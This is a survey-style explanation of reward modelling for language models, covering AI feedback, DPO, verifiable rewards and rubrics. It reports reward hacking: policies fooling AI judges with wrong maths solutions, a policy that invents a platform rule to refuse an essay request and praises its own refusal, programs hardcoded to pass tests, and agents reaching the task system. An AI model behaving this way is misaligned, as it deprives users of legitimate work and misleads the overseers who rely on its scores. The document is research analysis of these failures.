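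Developers use AI judgements, or AI feedback, in several ways. They can have a language model label comparisons and then train an ordinary reward model on the labels. They can leave out the reward model and have the language model score each response while the policy trains. They can also train a generative reward model, which writes out its verdict, usually after reasoning. Such a model can learn from human labels instead of AI ones. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained one on 261,760 human comparisons.

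### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) began with Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022). The method uses a short list of written principles, called the constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and revises the answer, and Anthropic fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits the principles. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices and uses it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

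According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the model trained on AI judgements was more helpful and more harmless than one trained with human feedback, although it had received no human data on harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. Anthropic also wanted to be able to change the objective without collecting new human labels. If people's preferences change, a developer can edit a principle the AI judges by and rerun the labelling, instead of paying people for new comparisons.

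*RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested AI labels directly against human ones on the same responses, which Anthropic did not do. A large language model, PaLM 2 L, read each prompt and two responses and wrote out reasoning about which was better. The researchers then asked for a verdict of "1" or "2" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each. They repeated this with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the results. For example, a response that got 80% when it came first and 40% when it came second would be labelled 60%. The reward model learned to predict these percentages instead of simple wins and losses.

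People then judged the trained policies. The table shows how often they preferred each policy's output to the starting policy's, and how many responses they considered harmless.

| Policy | Summaries preferred | Helpful replies preferred | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | 64% |
| Trained on human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |

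The small differences on summaries and helpful replies could be due to chance. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, the policy trained with human labels still beat the starting policy 61% of the time, and the one trained with AI labels beat it 59% of the time.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74% versus 79% on summaries and 68% versus 76% on helpfulness. People still liked the resulting policies equally, which is further evidence that a difference of a few points in a reward model's accuracy does little to predict the quality of the policy it will produce.

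In the same paper, the researchers also tried direct scoring. At each step of training, a language model rated the policy's response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length) over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the labels of a language model of the same size. The researchers suggest that direct scoring avoids losing information in training a reward model. They also suggest that it avoids staleness, because the judge was never trained on an earlier policy's responses. However, the judge is still fixed, and nothing guarantees that it will judge unfamiliar responses well.

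### What the same money buys

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, so comparing equal numbers of each understates the advantage of AI labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal budgets instead.

Banerjee and colleagues made synthetic data for two tasks, helpfulness and summarisation. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote prompts in the voice of randomly chosen characters, then wrote two responses to each prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared each pair of responses 32 times, in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. The human data came from public datasets. For helpfulness, they used HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. For summarisation, they used comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues.

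The synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 each for summarisation, including the cost of writing the text. The researchers estimated that a human pair costs $1.30. The table shows roughly how many pairs each budget bought.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs (helpfulness) | Synthetic pairs (summarisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
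| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Judging made up about 99% of the cost of the synthetic data, because each pair needed 32 verdicts. With one verdict, a helpfulness pair would have cost about 0.05 cents. Prices have fallen quickly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated in 2023 that labelling a pair of summaries twice with GPT-4 cost 6 cents, or 3 cents per verdict. Banerjee and colleagues paid about 0.06 cents per verdict on summaries, though with a different model.

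The researchers trained the base models Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each dataset, first fine-tuning them on the preferred responses and then using DPO on the pairs. A separate AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the models' answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred responses in the original datasets.

Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where they tried both. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got worse. When the helpfulness budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from a peak of 88% to 79%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the synthetic data limited the gains, since a single small model wrote all of it and a single judge labelled it.

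For the same spending, human data improved the models less than synthetic data did. On helpfulness, the human-labelled dataset HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Small amounts even made Qwen worse, cutting its win rate from 41% without training to 20% with $300 of human data. With $15,600 of human data, its win rate rose to 53%, still well below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars.

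Banerjee and colleagues tried spending between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones, but no mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. On summarisation, Llama scored between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even when 99% of the budget went on human pairs, the helpfulness mixture contained about 12,700 synthetic pairs and 9,900 human ones.

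### What the equal-budget test leaves open

The experiment trained no reward models, so it doesn't show which data would produce a better one. Reward models may have different data requirements. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, reward models needed several times as many well-chosen comparisons as policies trained with DPO did.

The synthetic data also differed from the human data in its prompts and responses, not just its labellers, and the models were trained to imitate the preferred responses before they learned from any comparison. Some of the advantage may therefore come from thousands of examples of how an assistant writes, which help a base model a lot when it has been trained on only 76 human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* is better evidence about the labels themselves because it kept the responses the same, and it found that AI and human labels performed about equally well.

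An AI judge may also favour models trained on AI labels. To check whether the judge disagreed with people, two of the researchers compared 50 pairs of responses per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80%. On summarisation, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%. With 50 pairs, chance could move any of these figures by about 12 points. The judge's instructions for summaries may matter more. The judge had to mark down summaries that repeated themselves or ran longer than the original post, and models trained on human data wrote summaries that were on average more than twice as long as those from models trained on AI labels (213 tokens compared with 92).

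Finally, the $1.30 price comes from an estimate for a different dataset, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. Banerjee and colleagues found that prices from $1.00 to $1.60 made little difference, but real prices vary far more. 10,000 human pairs would have cost $1,000 at $0.10 per pair, the bottom of the range that Skywork's developers estimated for their annotators, and $100,000 at $10 per pair. At the lower price, human data would have beaten synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models with the same $1,000 budget.

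The results also show that "human data" is too broad a category. Training on SHP made every model worse at helpfulness, even after the researchers filtered the data. A Reddit comment can score highly because it is funny or widely seen, so its score is a poor measure of its quality as an assistant's answer.

### Are AI labels consistent but biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of noise but little bias, and AI labels are the opposite. Noise is easier to deal with, because different people's random mistakes tend to cancel out. But if an AI judge always rates answers with bullet points higher, asking it 32 times won't remove that bias.

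AI judges are fairly consistent. In Banerjee and colleagues' labelling, individual verdicts matched the majority verdict 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. But repeating a judgement doesn't necessarily bring the labels closer to people's choices. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a single verdict from PaLM 2 L matched the human label on 78% of summaries. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts lowered this to between 73% and 76%, perhaps because random sampling produced worse explanations.

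The AI judge's 78% agreement with human labellers can't be compared directly with the 73–77% rate at which people agree with one another on the same kind of summaries. The 78% covers only comparisons where the human labeller was confident, which are easier to predict. Agreement also depends on which model is the judge, and fell to 63% with the smallest version of PaLM 2.

An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make more harmful errors, because its errors may be systematic. Suppose an AI judge and a human labeller each disagree with the majority on a quarter of pairs of answers. A reward model will learn little from the human's disagreements if they are random, but it will learn to reward confidence if the judge's disagreements all favour confident answers.

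*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges are biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from their own model family. The paper also compared the qualities that language models associate with popular posts to what people engaged with on real platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but did not reliably match real engagement, and the models seemed to put too much weight on explicit logical presentation. Engagement is a questionable measure of quality, so this shows that people and AI judges differ, but not which has better taste.

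Position bias is the easiest of these to correct. Xu and colleagues' generative reward model compares a response with a reference answer by answering "yes" or "no". They ask in both orders and set

reward = ½ × [P(yes, response first) + P(no, reference first)]

where each question asks whether the answer shown first is better. If the two answers are identical and the model says "yes" 70% of the time out of habit, the reward is ½ × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5, as it should be. The correction can't recover a preference that the bias has hidden, however. A judge that always chooses the first answer would give every response a reward of 0.5.

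Self-preference is harder to remove, although it matters less when both responses come from the same model, as they did in Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data. Using a judge from another model family may help, but different AI judges can also share preferences. Banerjee and colleagues' results are weak evidence of such a shared bias. Their evaluation judge agreed with a newer Qwen model on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, more often than it agreed with people, but the two levels of agreement were about the same after correcting for chance.

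The other half of Lambert's rule, that human labels have little bias, is doubtful. Many people like length and flattery, as the GPT-4o incident showed, and training can make such biases worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models on pairs designed to isolate one biasing feature at a time, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. It traced the biases to patterns in the models' training data.

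### Using people to correct the judge

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found no benefit from combining human and AI labels. A policy trained with a reward model based on both did no better than one trained with human labels alone. But simply pooling the labels gives a biased label the same weight as any other.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the AI judge's bias on a larger AI-labelled set, and reports better results than pooling the two sets. Lambert cites work that sends difficult comparisons to people and leaves the rest to AI models. Skywork's developers used human-checked examples to guide their AI labellers.

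Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually. He says many companies still see their human data as a major technical advantage, even though academic papers often report good results without any.

### What happens when a policy trains against an AI judge?

Mathematics is useful for studying overoptimisation because a program can check whether the judge was right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, using a frozen AI judge to provide the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right without reasoning first. The table shows results on new problems for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy before and after 150 training steps.

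| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The policies learned to write solutions that looked right. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Late in training, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of the small policy's wrong answers, an 8B Llama judge 76%, and a 7B OLMo judge 89%. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts raised the accuracy of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy by about 5 points, while no judge produced a clear gain. Neither kind of reward clearly helped the smaller policy, so the judges weren't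 necessarily the reason it failed to improve. These models are tiny by current standards, and Wang used no KL penalty.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether letting the judge reason helps, using a design like Gao and colleagues'. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. They then trained policies against each judge.

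Policies trained with judges that scored immediately eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising.

The rising gold score was misleading. Liu and colleagues read the best-scoring policy's responses and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it generated a claim that platform policy forbade writing essays, a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and then an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers revised the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against such tricks, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

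The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated this 8-billion-parameter policy's responses above those of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A related policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on creative writing and difficult prompts.

This is much stronger evidence that AI judges share weaknesses than their agreement on ordinary answers is. Anyone who wanted the essay would have noticed it was missing. Newer judges may resist this trick, but the experiment shows that a second AI judge is not an independent check on the first. A developer who trains against an AI judge needs people to read some of the results.

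Banerjee and colleagues' findings are less exposed to this problem because their policies learned from a fixed dataset and were never trained to maximise a judge's scores.

### Are generative reward models better than scalar ones?

Ordinary reward models are often called scalar because they output only a number. Whether scalar or generative models are more accurate seems to depend on size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The strong results of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, also show that generative models aren't better in general.

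Reasoning makes a given judge more accurate. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge matched the gold standard on 90.0% of comparisons when it answered immediately and 94.8% when it reasoned first. Longer reasoning also helped judges that scored single responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, they reached 80 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), 86 with 200 and 89 with 982. *RRC* (2026) likewise reports that its method of constructing rewards produced better policies when the generative reward model used more computing.

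Writing this much text takes a lot of compute during reinforcement learning, because the judge has to assess every response the policy produces. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run their reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 processor-hours. Banerjee and colleagues priced their 32B judge at $0.59 per million output tokens. At that rate, a million judgements of 982 tokens each would cost about $580, plus the cost of reading the responses. This is a tiny fraction of what a million human comparisons would cost, but a scalar model is cheaper still because it reads each response only once and writes nothing.

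Comparing responses in pairs takes even more computation. If the policy generates eight responses to a prompt, there are 28 pairs to judge, or 56 judgements if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored responses individually. *IRPM* (2026) describes methods that need fewer judgements, such as comparing every response with a single reference response, so that the number of judgements grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

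The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say that their pairwise model let the policy move relatively far from its starting point without reward hacking. This may be partly because their reward is the probability of beating a reference answer, which cannot exceed 1. Once a response has a 95% chance of winning, exaggerating the features the model rewards can add at most 0.05. But a developer could get the same ceiling from a scalar model by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between its scores for the response and the reference.

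Written reasoning does not guarantee a robust judge either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training against reasoning judges kept raising the gold score only if those judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason by trial and error, rewarded for matching the gold scores, led to the same collapse as judges that did not reason. A judge's accuracy poorly predicted this collapse. A 14B judge that scored immediately, using a list of criteria for each prompt, had an agreement of 89.7 with the gold judge, slightly higher than the best reasoning judge's 89.3, yet policies trained against it still collapsed. None of these experiments ran the test that would be most useful to a developer, which is to compare a Bradley–Terry reward model with a generative one and have people judge the resulting policies.

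Some researchers combine scalar and generative scoring to save computing. *CAMEL* (2026) uses the model's confidence in a quick verdict to decide when to reflect at greater length, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also combines the two kinds of scoring. A system that skips longer reflection when its quick verdict is confident would be vulnerable to a policy that learned to produce responses the quick scorer confidently misjudges.

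## Can training skip the reward model, or skip comparisons?

Training can skip the separate reward model, and it can also skip comparisons when a program can check the answers. Neither change removes the risk of optimising the wrong thing. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still learns a reward from comparisons, and a policy can exploit an incomplete test or a poorly chosen list of criteria much as it exploits a reward model. Some developers who publish their methods still rely on human preferences for open-ended requests.

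### How DPO hides a reward inside the policy

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for this policy. Lambert sets out how DPO rearranges the formula to find the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

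Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person preferred A to B, the margin is

m = β log [π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log [π(B)/π₀(B)]

and the loss is −log [1 / (1 + e^−m)], the same as for an ordinary reward model. DPO therefore does fit a reward, but an implicit one. A response's reward depends on how much more likely the policy has become to write it.

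Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, m is 0, the predicted preference for A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the policy three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, m becomes 0.1 × log 6, or 0.18. The predicted preference rises only to 54% and the loss falls to 0.61. For the predicted preference to reach 73%, the policy would have to raise the odds of A over B by a factor of 22,000. A small β therefore lets the policy move a long way from where it started.

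The margin would also be 0.18 if the policy became half as likely to write A and a twelfth as likely to write B. Lambert says DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared, which could be better or worse than either.

### DPO overoptimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). IPO and SLiC use the same implicit reward as DPO but different losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

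As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most policies did best after only a quarter of the usual single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold reward, fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence) fitted them about equally well.

DPO's loss always favours a wider margin, as an ordinary reward model's does, but IPO's loss, (m − 1)² for a margin m, pulls a margin of 3 back towards 1. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately with all three methods.

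Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that each comparison constrains only the relative probability of two responses, so very different policies can fit the same data. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relationship to the policy's win rate, so a developer can't use that accuracy to decide when to stop training. These models are small and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the implicit reward has the same basic weakness as an explicit one.

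DPO saves the work of training and running a reward model, but it needs just as many labels. Overfitting happens in the policy itself. DPO has no reward model to become outdated, but the stored comparisons become less relevant as the policy's responses change. It also cannot learn from unlabeled prompts, whereas a reward model can score any number of new responses.

### Offline and online versions

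Lambert concludes that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, based on several comparisons, some of which controlled for the data. One likely reason is that ordinary DPO is offline, so it learns from a fixed set of responses, often generated by other models. Online versions such as D2PO train on new pairs of responses from the current policy. They still avoid reinforcement learning, but they usually need a reward model or an AI judge to label the pairs.

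Developers still use the offline version widely because it is simple and lets them test new datasets quickly. Lambert thinks the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

Developers disagree about what data works best. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, included responses from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, used preferred responses from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. Counting the larger model's response as better every time nearly eliminates the cost of labels. But that response may not always be better, and the model being trained can easily learn the larger model's style instead of what makes its responses good.

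### Nash learning

Single scores cannot represent preferences that run in a cycle, so Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a preference model instead. It reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π over π′)]

where P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from a rival policy π′. The formula describes a game between two policies, and π* is its Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

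A population can have cyclic preferences even when no group within it does. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people always prefer answer B to A, 35% always prefer A to C, and 35% always prefer C to B. Each group chooses at random between the other pairs. B then beats A 65% of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5% of the time each.

If the dataset contains each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A slightly higher than B or C. A policy that only maximised this score would always write A, even though people choose B over A 65% of the time. The Nash policy writes A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

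That is true only in a limited sense. Nash learning can represent cyclic preferences, but the policy mixes its answers at random, without knowing which group a user belongs to. It also doesn't protect minority preferences. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, there is no cycle, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always writes the short one.

When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best score for a response depends on which other responses people compared it with, so a fixed reward model can become outdated as the policy changes. A preference model avoids this problem because it predicts the probability that people prefer one response to another, which doesn't depend on the policy. However, a frozen preference model can still misjudge unfamiliar responses, and it has to be trained on comparisons.

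*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) also trains on wins and losses, but it uses an existing language model as the judge and collects no new human labels. Its 7-billion-parameter policy competes against three other models, most often those with an Elo rating close to its own. After 500 training steps, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.6% to 38.0%, compared with 37.4% for a policy trained on a scalar reward model's scores.

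Training against any one of the three opponents gave only 34.3% to 35.8%. On this measure, judging responses in pairs was worse than scoring them unless the opponents varied, and even then it was only slightly better. To guard against the judge's possible bias towards length, Zhao and colleagues gave no reward to a response more than 300 words longer than the opponent's.

### Verifiable rewards

Some tasks need no human preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's 2026 technical report on two of its models, describes training on 2,847 problems from past programming competitions. The policy writes a C++ program, and the training system compiles it and runs it on that problem's tests. The reward is 1 if the program earns full credit and 0 otherwise.

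The policy writes 16 programs for each problem, and the reinforcement learning algorithm compares each program's reward with the group's average. If four programs pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing program is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. Training makes programs like the four that passed more likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, which is one reason developers measure how hard problems are before training.

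Mathematics and coding suit this method because a program can check the result, for example against a known solution. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, developers must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much. When NVIDIA trained a model to answer questions about videos, correct answers received the full reward if the reasoning was no longer than 1,024 tokens, and as little as 95% of it if the reasoning was longer.

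Verifiable rewards largely solve staleness, since a correct proof or program stays correct however the policy changes. There is also no reward model to overfit. People have to write problems and reliable tests instead of labelling responses, but one set of tests can grade millions of attempts.

The policy can still overfit to the tests. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only three lists. A program that stores the sorted version of each and prints the matching one will get full reward, although it can't sort any other list. Similarly, a policy that reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning will be rewarded if only the final answer is checked.

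Agents that use tools have more ways to cheat. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for tool-use tasks is mainly the share of required criteria that the agent meets. An agent that tries to reach the system running the task, or to insert instructions of its own, gets −0.25 however much of the task it completes. If the agent causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward is

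0.25c − 0.25

where c is the share of criteria met. An agent that meets every criterion but also deletes a file it should have left alone therefore gets 0 instead of 1. These penalties help only when the developers have anticipated the misbehaviour and can detect it.

Some rewards described as verifiable also depend on an AI judge. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare answers in mathematics and science with known solutions, presumably because a correct answer can be written in many ways. This is easier than judging an answer without a known solution, as Wang's judges had to in the experiments on school mathematics, so NVIDIA's judge should be harder to fool. But this method can't be used to judge whether a condolence letter is kind or a summary emphasises the right points.

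### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric extends automatic scoring to such tasks by dividing quality into separate criteria. An AI judge checks a response against each criterion, and the training program combines the results. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter requesting their deposit back.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount owed | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Sets a date for payment | 2 | No | Yes |
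| Stays polite | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Letter B wins, but Letter A would have won by 0.86 to 0.57 if politeness had a weight of 3 and the payment date a weight of 1. With either set of weights, misstating the law would not lower a letter's score, because no criterion covers legal accuracy. The result also depends on what the judge considers polite.

Rubrics replace comparisons with written criteria that a developer can inspect and change. Developers then have to write those criteria, often separately for every prompt, and run the judge. Rubrics work best when someone can say in advance what a good response contains. They are least useful for qualities that people recognise but can't describe, which were the original reason for learning from comparisons.

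A policy can also learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. A weak judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, an error that a stronger judge can correct. Or the rubric may leave out something important, in which case even a perfect judge gives the wrong score.

The paper reports evidence of the second problem. Even when a stronger judge provided the reward, judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges that assessed responses without them preferred the original model. All the judges were AI models, so the result doesn't show which policy people would prefer. But it does show that the rubric score can rise while overall quality declines, at least according to a strong AI judge.

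### Revising rubrics as the policy changes

A policy can also stop learning from a fixed rubric once all its responses meet the criteria and get the same score. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often scores were identical in a Qwen3 8B model that alternated between answering prompts for a fixed number of steps and learning to write better rubrics. After 200 steps, 32% of groups of responses had identical scores. The share was 27% to 29% between steps 400 and 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. In the second half of training, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

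Identical scores can mean that the rubric misses real differences, or that the responses are nearly the same. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, measures how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. It excludes the group from training if the responses are very similar. If they are varied, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as an example for improving the rubrics. When too many groups have uniformly high scores, the model switches from answering prompts to writing rubrics, then switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

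The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks after 500 policy updates from the same starting model.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 63.5 |
| Fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 | 71.0 |
| Rubrics updated on a fixed schedule | 71.3 |
| RACE | 73.0 |

With RACE, about 24.5% of groups had identical scores overall, and this share did not keep rising. The gap between RACE and the scalar reward model is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from two reasoning benchmarks and the scores on school mathematics were almost equal. All eight benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, so they provide little evidence about advice or creative writing, where developers most need an alternative to comparisons.

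RACE also shares a weakness with reward models that retrain on their own labels. It rewards a new rubric for keeping the old rubric's ordering of two saved responses and widening the gap between their scores, so a rubric that corrected a wrong ordering would lose reward.

On RewardBench 2, changing the judge raised scores by about 17 points, while changing how the model learned to write rubrics raised them by two or three. With the small judge used in training, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2, compared with 46.0 for rubrics updated on a fixed schedule. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the scores were 65.7 and 63.4.

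### What current models train on

In several technical reports from 2026, developers combine these signals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses simple rules and test cases where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaces scalar reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

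This is a clear change from DeepSeek R1, an earlier model, whose last training stage Lambert describes as combining verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. DeepSeek says the new approach still needs some human annotations, but only a minimal set. Having the policy judge its own answers also risks the feedback of errors that Singhal and colleagues suspected in their experiments.

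NVIDIA has kept more of the older method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage whose data comes from HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena votes and a synthetic safety dataset. The reward model, a generative model with 235 billion parameters trained using the HelpSteer3 method, compares every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt. The training also gives a bonus to concise answers that are good enough.

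For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA first ran verifiable rewards and RLHF together, sending each response to the appropriate checker or reward model. It then trained separate teacher models for different skills. The conversation teacher learned mainly through RLHF, with newly collected preference data. A generative reward model compared the teacher's responses with those of Gemma 4 31B, and the reward was the average of the scores on each criterion of a rubric. The rubric supplemented the preference data instead of replacing it.

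NVIDIA then combined the teachers through distillation. The final model writes a response, and a teacher's probabilities determine whether each word becomes more or less likely. The conversation teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. Preferences therefore still shape the final model, although no reward model scores its responses during distillation. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialist models in a similar way.

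These reports come from developers that release their models' weights. Lambert says that developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training. He describes ChatGPT and Claude as products of many rounds of training by 2026, but outsiders don't know how much of the reward comes from human comparisons, AI judges or automatic checks. OpenAI revealed in its account of the GPT-4o failure that it was combining several reward signals in 2025, but it didn't say how much each one counted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies still train their latest models against a fixed reward model built from human comparisons.
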